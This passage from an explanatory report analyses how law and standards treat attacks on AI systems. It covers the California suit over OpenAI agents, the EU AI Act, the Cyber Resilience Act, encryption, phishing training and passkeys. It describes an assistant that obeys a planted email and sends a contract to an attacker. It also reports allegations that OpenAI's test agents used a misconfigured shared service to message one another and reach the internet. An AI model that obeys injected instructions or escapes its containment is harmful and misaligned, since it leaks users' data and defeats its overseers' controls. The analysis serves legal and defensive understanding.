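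*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (YAC News, 2026) describes the alleged failure in more detail. Each agent had its own isolated environment, but many shared a service for downloading software. OpenAI had misconfigured that service, and the agents used it to message one another and then to reach the internet. A plaintiff can criticise such a mistake without proving that anyone knows how to make a model obedient, because configuring a shared service is ordinary engineering. Lawyers for someone in Anna's position would want to find a similar mistake in the software around her assistant.

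The other part concerns what OpenAI told customers and the public. According to the complaint, the company assured them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If the evidence supports these claims, the state could show that OpenAI's statements were misleading even if a judge found it hard to decide how much containment was reasonable.

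OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to steps it has taken since July, including stronger safeguards and published technical reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that pointing to other labs is a weak defence if they have been careless in the same way. It would be a better defence if OpenAI could show that the other labs had tried harder and failed for the same technical reasons. The court has not yet ruled on any of this, and the state's account consists of allegations.

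The nuisance claim is the less conventional of the two. Public nuisance began with things like blocked roads and foul smells, and courts disagree about how far it extends to modern business. California's courts have been fairly receptive. In 2017, an appeals court there upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can argue that it was running an internal test and was not promoting anything to the people its agents harmed. The state can reply that this makes things worse, because those people never chose to deal with OpenAI and could do little to protect themselves.

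California wants an injunction, repayment of money and profits, an order to end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If it wins, the judge will have to decide how to word the orders. An order telling OpenAI to separate its test environments from the internet would be fairly easy to enforce, but one telling it to test its models safely would lead to disputes over what safety requires. The same problem defeated the FTC's order in LabMD.

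## Which laws and standards already name attacks that trick AI?

Under a general duty of reasonable security, a judge or regulator decides afterwards which precautions a company should have taken. Some newer laws and standards name specific attacks on AI systems or precautions against them. Most of the binding provisions are in two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Highest fine |
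|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 5, new bans on sexual imagery | Providers and professional users of any AI system | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of hardware and software | September 11, 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% |
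| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Makers of hardware and software | December 11, 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |

The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching Article 15 and up to €50 million for breaching the Cyber Resilience Act.

A rule for Anna's assistant could require a result, such as planted emails never redirecting a document. It could instead require a process, such as testing for planted emails before release, or a specific control, such as asking Anna before sending a file to a new address. A vendor can show that it ran the tests or built the approval step, but with current models it cannot show that planted emails never work.

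### Article 15 and prompt injection

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The cybersecurity duty in *Article 15*, paragraph 5, requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities and change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

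Prompt injection is not on the list. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before the attack had a name. The Act probably covers it anyway, because the list only gives things that the measures must include, and the general duty covers any exploited vulnerability. The phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake also fits the email to Anna's assistant fairly well, though a vendor could reply that the model made no mistake, because it followed an instruction, as its developers had trained it to do.

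The word "unauthorised" causes less trouble in Article 15 than in the CFAA. Article 15 covers attempts to alter what the system does, and nobody had authorised Anna's attacker to do that, even though the attacker had permission to email her. A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is a harder case, because the customer may not be a third party.

The paragraph's next sentence softens "resilient", which on its own seems to require a result, by asking for solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. This is close to a reasonable security standard with a list of attacks added. Providers must also state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state how often attacks succeed. A hospital could therefore learn how accurately a diagnostic tool reads ordinary scans without learning how accurately it reads doctored ones.

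Benchmarks may not fill that gap soon. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, machine-learning researchers study changes in a model's output caused by attackers as well as by unfamiliar data. The Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, so a benchmark could measure robustness in the Act's sense without testing resistance to attacks.

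### Most everyday agents are not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Software that scores job applicants falls under employment, so its provider will have to deal with the hidden line in a CV that David C described. An assistant that sends contracts is outside these fields, as are most shopping, browsing and coding agents. Article 15 may also not cover an agent that can empty a customer's cryptocurrency wallet, even though tricking it could do far more harm than one bad interview.

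A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Union narrowed this category in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the digital omnibus. A system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

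Anna's employer could still bring the assistant into the high-risk class by using it to rank job applicants. The employer might then legally become the provider, with a provider's duties. Under the omnibus, the original vendor would have to give the employer technical access for testing and tell it about known limitations and failure modes, presumably including what the vendor knew about prompt injection. The vendor can easily avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in a contract, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

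### The postponement

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. According to its preamble, the delay was due to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet.

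The Act will exempt most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Whether AI software keeps the exemption depends largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, because a new model can be much easier or harder to trick than the old one. A vendor that upgrades the model in its recruitment software every few months would then soon lose the exemption, while a vendor that still uses an old, easily tricked model would keep it.

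### A standard for trickery

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the technical detail. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the part of the law it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

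The draft on cybersecurity is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. It went out for comment in May 2026, and a notice from DIN, the German standards body, lists July 15 as the end of the public enquiry (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for standards of this kind. If the enquiry goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. A related standard on quality management was adopted on July 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

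The draft fills the gap in the Act's vocabulary by defining both direct and indirect prompt injection. It also classes the extraction of system prompts as a confidentiality attack. A company like OpenEvidence with a high-risk product in Europe would therefore have to protect its system prompt, and could not rely only on suing anyone who extracts it. The separate definitions of prompt injection are useful because the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which describes a few altered pixels much better than a whole sentence addressed to an assistant.

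The coverage is uneven. Data poisoning has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. Threats to generative models share one heading and get at most about a page, from page 35 to the start of the next chapter on page 36.

The draft mostly requires providers to follow a process of identifying vulnerabilities and threats, choosing measures, testing them and documenting their choices. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they may use another and justify it in writing. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate every risk, and there is no guarantee against all attacks. A chapter on testing includes a heading for acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a test result is good enough. These criteria will determine how far the final standard requires any particular level of resistance.

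### The most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Their duties include carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, and ensuring adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, adds that this protection should take account of leaks, theft and the circumvention of safety measures, the last of which indirectly refers to jailbreaking. But the recital's examples of good protection concern model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and would do more to prevent theft of the model than to stop someone tricking it.

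Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in another adequate way. The code calls for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only with proof that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so disputes over fines will again involve arguments about what a careful developer would have done.

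One stolen contract is not a systemic risk. Anna's lawyers could point out that thousands of products may share the same model and its weakness, and the legal definition does refer to risks that can spread at scale across the value chain. But the developer has a good answer, because the definition covers only risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and planted sentences trick weaker models too.

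### A ban that depends on safeguards

The AI Act's newest rule, which is also its most direct about jailbreaks, has applied since December 2, 2026. It bans certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

Selling a system designed for this is illegal. A general image generator can also be illegal if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The omnibus mentions refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Its preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even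 when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

This comes closer than Article 15 to requiring a result. A risk assessment alone won't protect a provider if a well-known wording still gets past the safeguards every time. The provider doesn't have to stop every attempt, since a single success that nobody can repeat would not be a reproducible outcome. When someone reports a working jailbreak, the provider has to correct it.

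The ban also covers professional users who deliberately generate this material, including by getting around safeguards. A regulator does not have to decide whether such a user entered an unauthorised area of the model, the question that makes jailbreaking difficult to handle under the CFAA. A person acting in a purely personal capacity is not a "deployer" under the Act, so ordinary criminal law has to cover them.

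Legislators could write this rule because they had chosen a specific harm and could describe the forbidden output. A similar rule for Anna's assistant would be much harder to write. Sending a contract to a new address is usually what the user wants, and the output itself doesn't show whether an attacker caused it.

### Is a tendency to obey strangers a vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including many office assistants that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover. It also covers the maker's remote servers if the product can't work without them. The law regulates products, so it generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The makers of two assistants that behave identically may therefore have different duties, depending on whether the customer installs anything.

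From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of each product and, based on that assessment, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also protect the confidentiality of data, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and reduce the impact of incidents. If they build in someone else's component, such as a language model, they must exercise due diligence over it. None of these requirements mentions prompt injection.

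The law defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and counts it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practice. These definitions are broad enough to cover an assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails, a weakness well known in the industry. Read literally, the law would then ban every assistant that reads mail from strangers and can act on it, since no vendor can remove the weakness.

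Legislators probably did not intend this, and the requirements apply only where the risk assessment makes them relevant. A more workable reading separates a model's general tendency to follow planted text from the particular routes attackers can use to exploit it. EchoLeak was one such route, which had an entry in vulnerability databases and which Microsoft closed. On this reading, the vendor would address the tendency in its risk assessment and would have to fix each known route. Anna's vendor knows that its assistant can email a contract to an address that first appeared in a stranger's message, so it would have to close that route or explain convincingly why the remaining risk was acceptable.

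The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the law on July 27, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to consult it so that they interpret the law consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Reporting within 24 hours

Since September 11, 2026, ahead of the 2027 date, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even for products they sold earlier. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as its *Single Reporting Platform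 (SRP)* explains.

A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Suppose Anna's company finds the attacker's email and the assistant's log and sends both to the vendor. If obeying the email was a vulnerability, the vendor's 24 hours to report it have probably begun. Arguing that the attacker never accessed the file store would not help the vendor, because the definition covers exploiting a weakness even if the attacker never entered anything. EchoLeak would not have required this kind of report, since nobody is known to have used it against a customer.

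The vendor may have to report the incident even if it denies there was a vulnerability. Severe incidents include events that compromise sensitive data, according to TechTarget, and a confidential contract could count as sensitive data. They also include the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. Lawyers could argue over whether a planted sentence is "code", as they could under the CFAA, but the leaked data in Anna's case makes that argument unnecessary.

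The timetable suits ordinary bugs better than it suits prompt injection. If the vulnerability is the model's general tendency to follow injected instructions, the vendor would report it once and might never file a final report, because no complete fix will become available. If each route of attack is a separate vulnerability, the vendor can close it and file a final report, but the vendor of a popular assistant could have to file reports continually. The second approach seems more useful, because the authorities would learn which routes attackers were using.

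The two EU laws also overlap. Under the omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves duplicate paperwork, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. The declaration must therefore address whether the model can be tricked, as well as general security measures such as passwords and updates.

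### Voluntary baselines in Britain and the United States

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are organized into 13 principles, from design to disposal, and both list indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

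Much of this is process. Companies should model threats, document their systems and test them before release. But one of the code's rules would matter a good deal to Anna. An AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs to function, and the company should assess the risk of granting them. An assessor could ask why an assistant for internal paperwork is allowed to email anyone. The vendor would answer that customers want it to, and the word "needs" leaves room for that argument.

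Following ETSI's standard creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for that purpose. The standard may still influence what courts and customers regard as normal care.

NIST, the US standards agency, names and classifies these attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in March 2025. The taxonomy includes direct and indirect prompt injection and describes the limits of known defences. It sets no requirements, and NIST has no power to impose duties on private companies, but a claimant could use it to show that a vendor should have foreseen an attack. Foreseeability was a large part of the FTC's argument against Guess.

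In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes an organisation should aim for, such as knowing its assets and managing access to them, and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. A separate project adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, with one set for single agents and another for groups of agents. That project is the most likely of these to produce named controls that an auditor could check.

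National cyber agencies tend to give firmer design advice. David C's advice for the UK's NCSC, for example, is to limit a model's tools with conventional software. The German and French agencies' joint design principles from 2025 similarly advise against blind trust in language-model systems and recommend restricting what they can access. None of this advice binds Anna's vendor, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody knew what to do.

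New York's financial regulator requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to follow its cybersecurity regulation, and in October 2024 it published a letter explaining how those rules apply to AI. The letter adds no new duties. It mainly covers criminals who use AI to deceive people, for example with faked voices, but it also advises firms to watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract customers' data. If Anna worked for a New York insurer, the regulator would look first at her employer, to see whether it had assessed the assistant's risks, checked the vendor's security and limited what the assistant could open.

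### Two vendors and the same email

These differences matter most when a vendor has done one thing well and neglected another. Alder and Birch, two invented companies, each sell an assistant like Anna's. Alder tests its product every month, documents the results and tells customers that 1% of planted instructions succeed, but its assistant can email anyone. Birch has never tested its product or written a risk assessment, but its assistant cannot send a file to a new address until the user has approved that address in a separate window.

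| Instrument | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, if the product were high-risk | Good evidence of care, though it may have to justify open email | Likely breach, with no tests or risk assessment to show |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Paperwork in order, but a known route remains open | Safer default, but in breach for the missing risk assessment |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Falls short if the assistant doesn't need to email everyone | Strong on permissions, fails on testing |
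| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Fits well | A useful control with no process around it |
| New York's rules, if a bank is the customer | The bank can review the tests and must decide whether to limit outgoing mail | The bank has little evidence to review |

The attacker's email could succeed at Alder, but at Birch it would fail unless Anna approved the strange address. Yet Alder would do better in most rows, because rules about tests and documents are easier to write and enforce than rules about how a product behaves under attack. To prevent this particular theft, a regulator would do better to require Birch's approval window.

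That would not be enough in general. If both companies' customers used the assistants to rank job applicants, a hidden line in a CV could trick Birch's product without sending any file outside the company, so the approval window would never appear. Alder's monthly tests might find the problem, but only if someone had thought to include a CV.

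## Why do encryption and phishing training count as adequate security today?

Birch's approval window would probably have saved Anna's contract, but no law requires a vendor to build one. Laws on ordinary computing are more specific. Several name encryption, which makes data unreadable to anyone without a secret key, and several require employers to train staff in security. That training usually covers phishing messages, which trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file.

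The case for encryption is much stronger than the case for phishing training. Encryption has a mathematical guarantee, while large experiments have found that the training, as most employers run it, barely changes how often people click on phishing links.

### Where the law names them

| Law | Who must comply | Encryption | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Most organisations that handle personal data in the EU | Where appropriate to the risk | Not on its list of security measures |
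| HIPAA Security Rule | US health providers, insurers and their contractors | A mechanism for it, where reasonable | For the whole workforce |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | US lenders, tax preparers and similar businesses | For customer data, both stored and sent over outside networks | For personnel, updated as risks change |
| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Banks, insurers and other firms the state licenses | For nonpublic data, both stored and sent over outside networks | At least yearly, including social engineering |

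The GDPR's Article 32 gives encryption as an example of a suitable measure but lets companies judge when they need it. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, is stricter about training than about encryption. Its security rule requires a training programme for all members of the workforce, including managers, as the US health department stressed in its *July 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter*.

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2025), lets a business use another control if encryption is infeasible and the person in charge of its security approves. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, used to allow the same, but its amendments in the *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) kept the exception only for stored data and removed it for data crossing outside networks.

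Encryption helps a company most after a breach. Under HHS guidance, health data counts as secured if the company encrypted it by a recognised method and nobody has breached the key, which the company should store separately. According to Hunton's *HHS Issues Information Security Guidance Related to HITECH Act Breach Notice Obligations*, the company then doesn't have to notify patients, HHS or the media, and more than 45 state laws had already taken a similar approach to encrypted data. The GDPR's Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, also excuses a company from telling the people affected if encryption made their data unintelligible to the thief.

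California requires notice when someone takes unencrypted personal data, or encrypted data along with the key, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Consumers can also sue over some breaches of unencrypted data. Revision Legal's *California Data Breach Notification Law Update* gives the damages as $100 to $750 per person, so a breach affecting 10,000 people could cost between $1 million and $7.5 million. California has since raised both figures slightly for inflation. Phishing training brings no comparable exemption, so a company must still give notice when a trained employee clicks on a phishing link and the breach meets the same conditions.

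These exemptions would give Anna's employer little protection if the stolen contract contained personal data. The employer's file store may well encrypt everything on disk, but the assistant opens the file with Anna's permission and sends the attacker a readable copy, so the attacker doesn't need the key.

### What naming a control changes

A regulator usually has to argue about risks and costs to show that a company's security was unreasonable. But if a rule names a control, the regulator can start by showing that the company lacks it. In New York, a single failure to meet an obligation is a violation. Each year, a licensed firm's top executive and its security chief must also sign either a statement that the firm materially complied or an admission that it didn't, with a list of the sections it breached.

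Encryption and training are also easier to audit. Checking whether a laptop's disk is encrypted takes a few minutes, and a training system can list everyone who is overdue. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company is secure overall. But a training record shows only that people took a course, and none of the training rules in the table requires an employer to show that the course reduced phishing.

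A defendant gains some certainty about what to do before an attack and, in some states, a safe harbour, which protects it from liability if it meets a stated condition. Under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company can defend itself against certain data breach claims if it followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. According to the Ohio Legislature, a company that proves this defence is not liable for damages in a tort claim, such as negligence, alleging that it lacked reasonable security.

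Other states offer less protection. A 2025 Texas law protects a qualifying business only from punitive damages, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025), and applies only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to National Law Review. According to Crowell's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), the group of such states is growing, most recently with Oklahoma, and some of them protect companies from class actions instead.

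Loose wording can also protect an organization whose control failed. In 2012 and 2013, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas lost three unencrypted devices holding patients' data, some to theft. HHS fined it $4,348,000. A federal appeals court threw out the fine in 2021, partly because the HIPAA rule "requires only 'a mechanism' for encryption", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021). The hospital had a mechanism, and the rule did not require it to protect every device. The court also had other grounds, and HHS had already conceded it could not defend a fine above $450,000, according to Justia's *M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

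HHS proposed a stricter rule in January 2025, with new requirements for encryption and login checks, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that the department will adopt only the less controversial parts.

### What encryption guarantees

The Safeguards Rule and New York's regulation require companies to encrypt data on a disk or crossing an outside network. The company's own servers can still decrypt it. End-to-end encryption is stronger, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. If Anna and Ben used a messaging app with this protection, it would work roughly like this:

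1. Each phone generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the app's server, which passes it to anyone who wants to write.
2. Anna's phone combines her private key with Ben's public key to get a secret number. Ben's phone combines his private key with Anna's public key and gets the same number.
3. Anna's phone uses the secret number to scramble the message, and adds a tag that will reveal any change to it.
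4. The server delivers the scrambled message without being able to read it.
5. Ben's phone checks the tag and unscrambles the message.

A small example shows how two people can agree on a secret in public. Both phones start with the public numbers 5 and 23. Anna's private key is 6, so her phone divides 5⁶ by 23 and publishes the remainder, 8. Ben's private key is 15, so his phone does the same with 5¹⁵ and publishes 19. Anna's phone then divides 19⁶ by 23, Ben's divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 has to work backwards to one of the private keys. Trial and error is enough with numbers this small, but real apps use enormous numbers, and usually a variant of this method based on curves.

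Cryptographers define the protection with a guessing game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, such as "Sign it" and "Drop it". The system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. Someone who ignores the encrypted text will be right half the time. An encryption scheme is secure if, for every attacker with bounded computing power,

Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ + ε(n),

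where n is the length of the key in bits and ε(n) is negligible. As the key gets longer, a negligible quantity shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one divided by any other fixed power of n. The attacker's computing time may grow with n, but only as fast as some fixed power of it. This limit is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine testing a trillion keys a second for a century would try about one in 100,000 trillion of them. The cryptographic guarantee covers every method that an attacker with limited computing power could use, including those nobody has thought of yet. A vendor's report that 2% of planted instructions succeeded in its test is a much weaker kind of claim, since it describes only the attacks that the vendor tried.

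Encryption depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A better algorithm or a large quantum computer could break a particular scheme. The Safeguards Rule allows for this in its definition of encryption. According to the FTC's guide to the rule, encrypted data must have a low probability of being understood without the key, the method must follow current cryptographic standards, and the company must safeguard the key. HHS instead lists particular technical publications in its guidance. The guidance, which HHS last reviewed in 2013, still cites FIPS 140-2, a federal standard that a newer version has replaced.

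### What encryption leaves open

A dishonest server could give Anna its own public key and claim it was Ben's. Some apps therefore show both people a code to compare in person or over the phone. If the codes match, Anna knows she has Ben's key.

Encryption also doesn't protect the devices at each end. Anna's phone has to show her the message, so malware on the phone can read it too. An AI assistant that reads her messages for her has the same access to them as that malware, but with her consent.

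Encryption also can't make the other person honest. Ben can forward Anna's message to a competitor, and a stranger can send her an encrypted lie. The assistant would have followed the email that redirected her contract even if that email had been perfectly encrypted.

### How well phishing training works

Employers train staff to recognize attempts to trick them. In a simulated campaign, the employer or a contractor sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email and records who clicks the link. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining that the email was a test and how they could have spotted it. Security companies call this embedded training, and many employers combine it with a yearly online course.

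*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of embedded phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the trial included 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to five groups of roughly equal size. Employees in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked a link in a simulated phishing email. Those in the other groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

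On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In a statistical model that accounted for which emails people received, trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval: 5% to 13.7%). The effect is probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

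A reduction this small hardly affects an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose 10% of untrained employees would click the link in a phishing email, and the attacker sends it to 100 of them. If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.997%. Training that lowers the click rate to 8.3% reduces this chance to 99.98%.

Part of the explanation is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed only 24% of them. In the interactive groups, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed the static training had no such reduction, which is some evidence that the interactive version taught them something.

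The yearly course did no better. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because the centre didn't assign the course at random and had no comparison group that never took it.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found worse results. It followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Some who fell for a simulated email were sent to a page of voluntary training, with advice, a video and quizzes. The training made people more likely to fall for later emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that it may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

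A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), was a little more favourable. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, training produced small improvements, but employees did just as well after an email that only warned them of consequences if they failed again, so the reminder seems to have mattered more than the training content. The study, which included interviews with 25 employees, also describes training as a possible source of misunderstandings and overconfidence.

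Ho and colleagues review many other studies that found larger benefits. In laboratory experiments, volunteers who received training got better at telling phishing from genuine mail. In workplaces, Kumaraguru and colleagues and Hillman and colleagues found that employees clicked less as campaigns went on. From eight months of results at a company with 19,000 employees, Siadati and colleagues concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive attacks. A survey of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training.

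These results are less relevant to ordinary employers than they seem. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, whereas most of the San Diego employees closed the training page almost immediately. The workplace studies had no randomised control group, so clicks may have fallen because the later emails were less convincing. The Korean organisations that trained more may also have spent more on everything else. What people learn also seems to fade, as several studies found that quiz scores fell back to their starting level within four or five months. This suggests that a yearly course is too infrequent.

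Training may have benefits that click rates don't measure. Ho and colleagues did not record how many employees reported the emails. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and found that a large company could detect a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch. They also found that short warnings above suspicious emails worked well, and that adding detailed reasons did not make the warnings noticeably better.

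The best trials suggest that the usual phishing training package at most slightly reduces clicks on phishing links. Employers who buy it also get a completion record that satisfies regulators, which probably explains the package's popularity better than the reduction in clicks does.

### Logging in when the person has been fooled

A passkey addresses one common kind of phishing, the fake login page, by replacing the password with a pair of keys that the user's device creates for one website. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the user's encrypted backup.

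When Anna logs in, the site sends her device a random number. She unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the number together with the website's address, which her browser supplies. The site checks the signature with the public key. If a phishing email has taken her to an imitation of the site, the browser supplies the imitation's address, and her device has no passkey for that address. Even if Anna believes the page is genuine, she has no password to type into it, and the device won't sign in there.

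A passkey can't stop Anna from paying a false invoice or installing malware, and an attacker who controls her device may be able to use her accounts once she logs in. Many sites also keep a password as a backup, which criminals can still phish for.

The law has moved only partly in this direction. The Safeguards Rule and New York's regulation require multi-factor authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a token. Since November 2025, New York's requirement has applied, with some exceptions, to everyone who accesses a covered firm's information systems, according to National Law Review. But a password followed by a six-digit code can meet the definition, and a fake page can collect both and pass them to the real site within seconds. A firm can therefore comply with the rules even if its login fails whenever an employee falls for such a page.

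A passkey wouldn't have stopped Anna's attacker either, because the attacker never logged in. But the idea of a control that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement carries over to AI. Some designs for AI agents aim to limit a model's actions even after an attacker has tricked it.

### What an AI equivalent would have to show

Phishing training became a legal requirement without anyone having to show that it works well, and the same could happen with a control for AI. A control should meet four conditions before it gets the same legal standing as encryption.

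A safeguard for an AI system should have a stated guarantee or a measured effect. "The assistant cannot send a file to an address the user has not approved" is a guarantee, and an engineer can examine the software that enforces it. Training a model to resist planted instructions can offer only a measured effect, and a number without a comparison can mislead. In the San Diego trial, click rates differed so much between emails that an employer who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would have seen clicks fall by more than 90%, even if employees had learned nothing. A vendor should therefore report results on the same attacks with and without its defence, and include attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

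A company also needs to name the threat its control covers. Encryption protects against eavesdroppers and passkeys protect against fake login pages, and neither has failed if a false invoice gets through. Birch could accurately say its window prevents files from going to unapproved addresses. But if Birch advertised the window as protection against prompt injection, a customer who used the assistant to rank job applicants would be badly misled.

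An outsider should be able to test a security claim. Anyone can build a lookalike site and check that a passkey won't work there. Testing an AI assistant takes more cooperation, because the tester needs a working copy, attacks the vendor hasn't prepared for, and permission to try them without risking a lawsuit under the CFAA.

Finally, the burden of a security measure has to be tolerable. Encryption now runs on ordinary phones without the owner noticing. A half-hour annual course for 20,000 employees takes 10,000 working hours a year, which is a lot for an effect that nobody can detect. With an AI assistant, the main burden may be the loss of useful work it would otherwise do. An assistant that ignored everything in Anna's mailbox would have stopped her attacker, but it would also have missed a genuine email from Ben about his new address.

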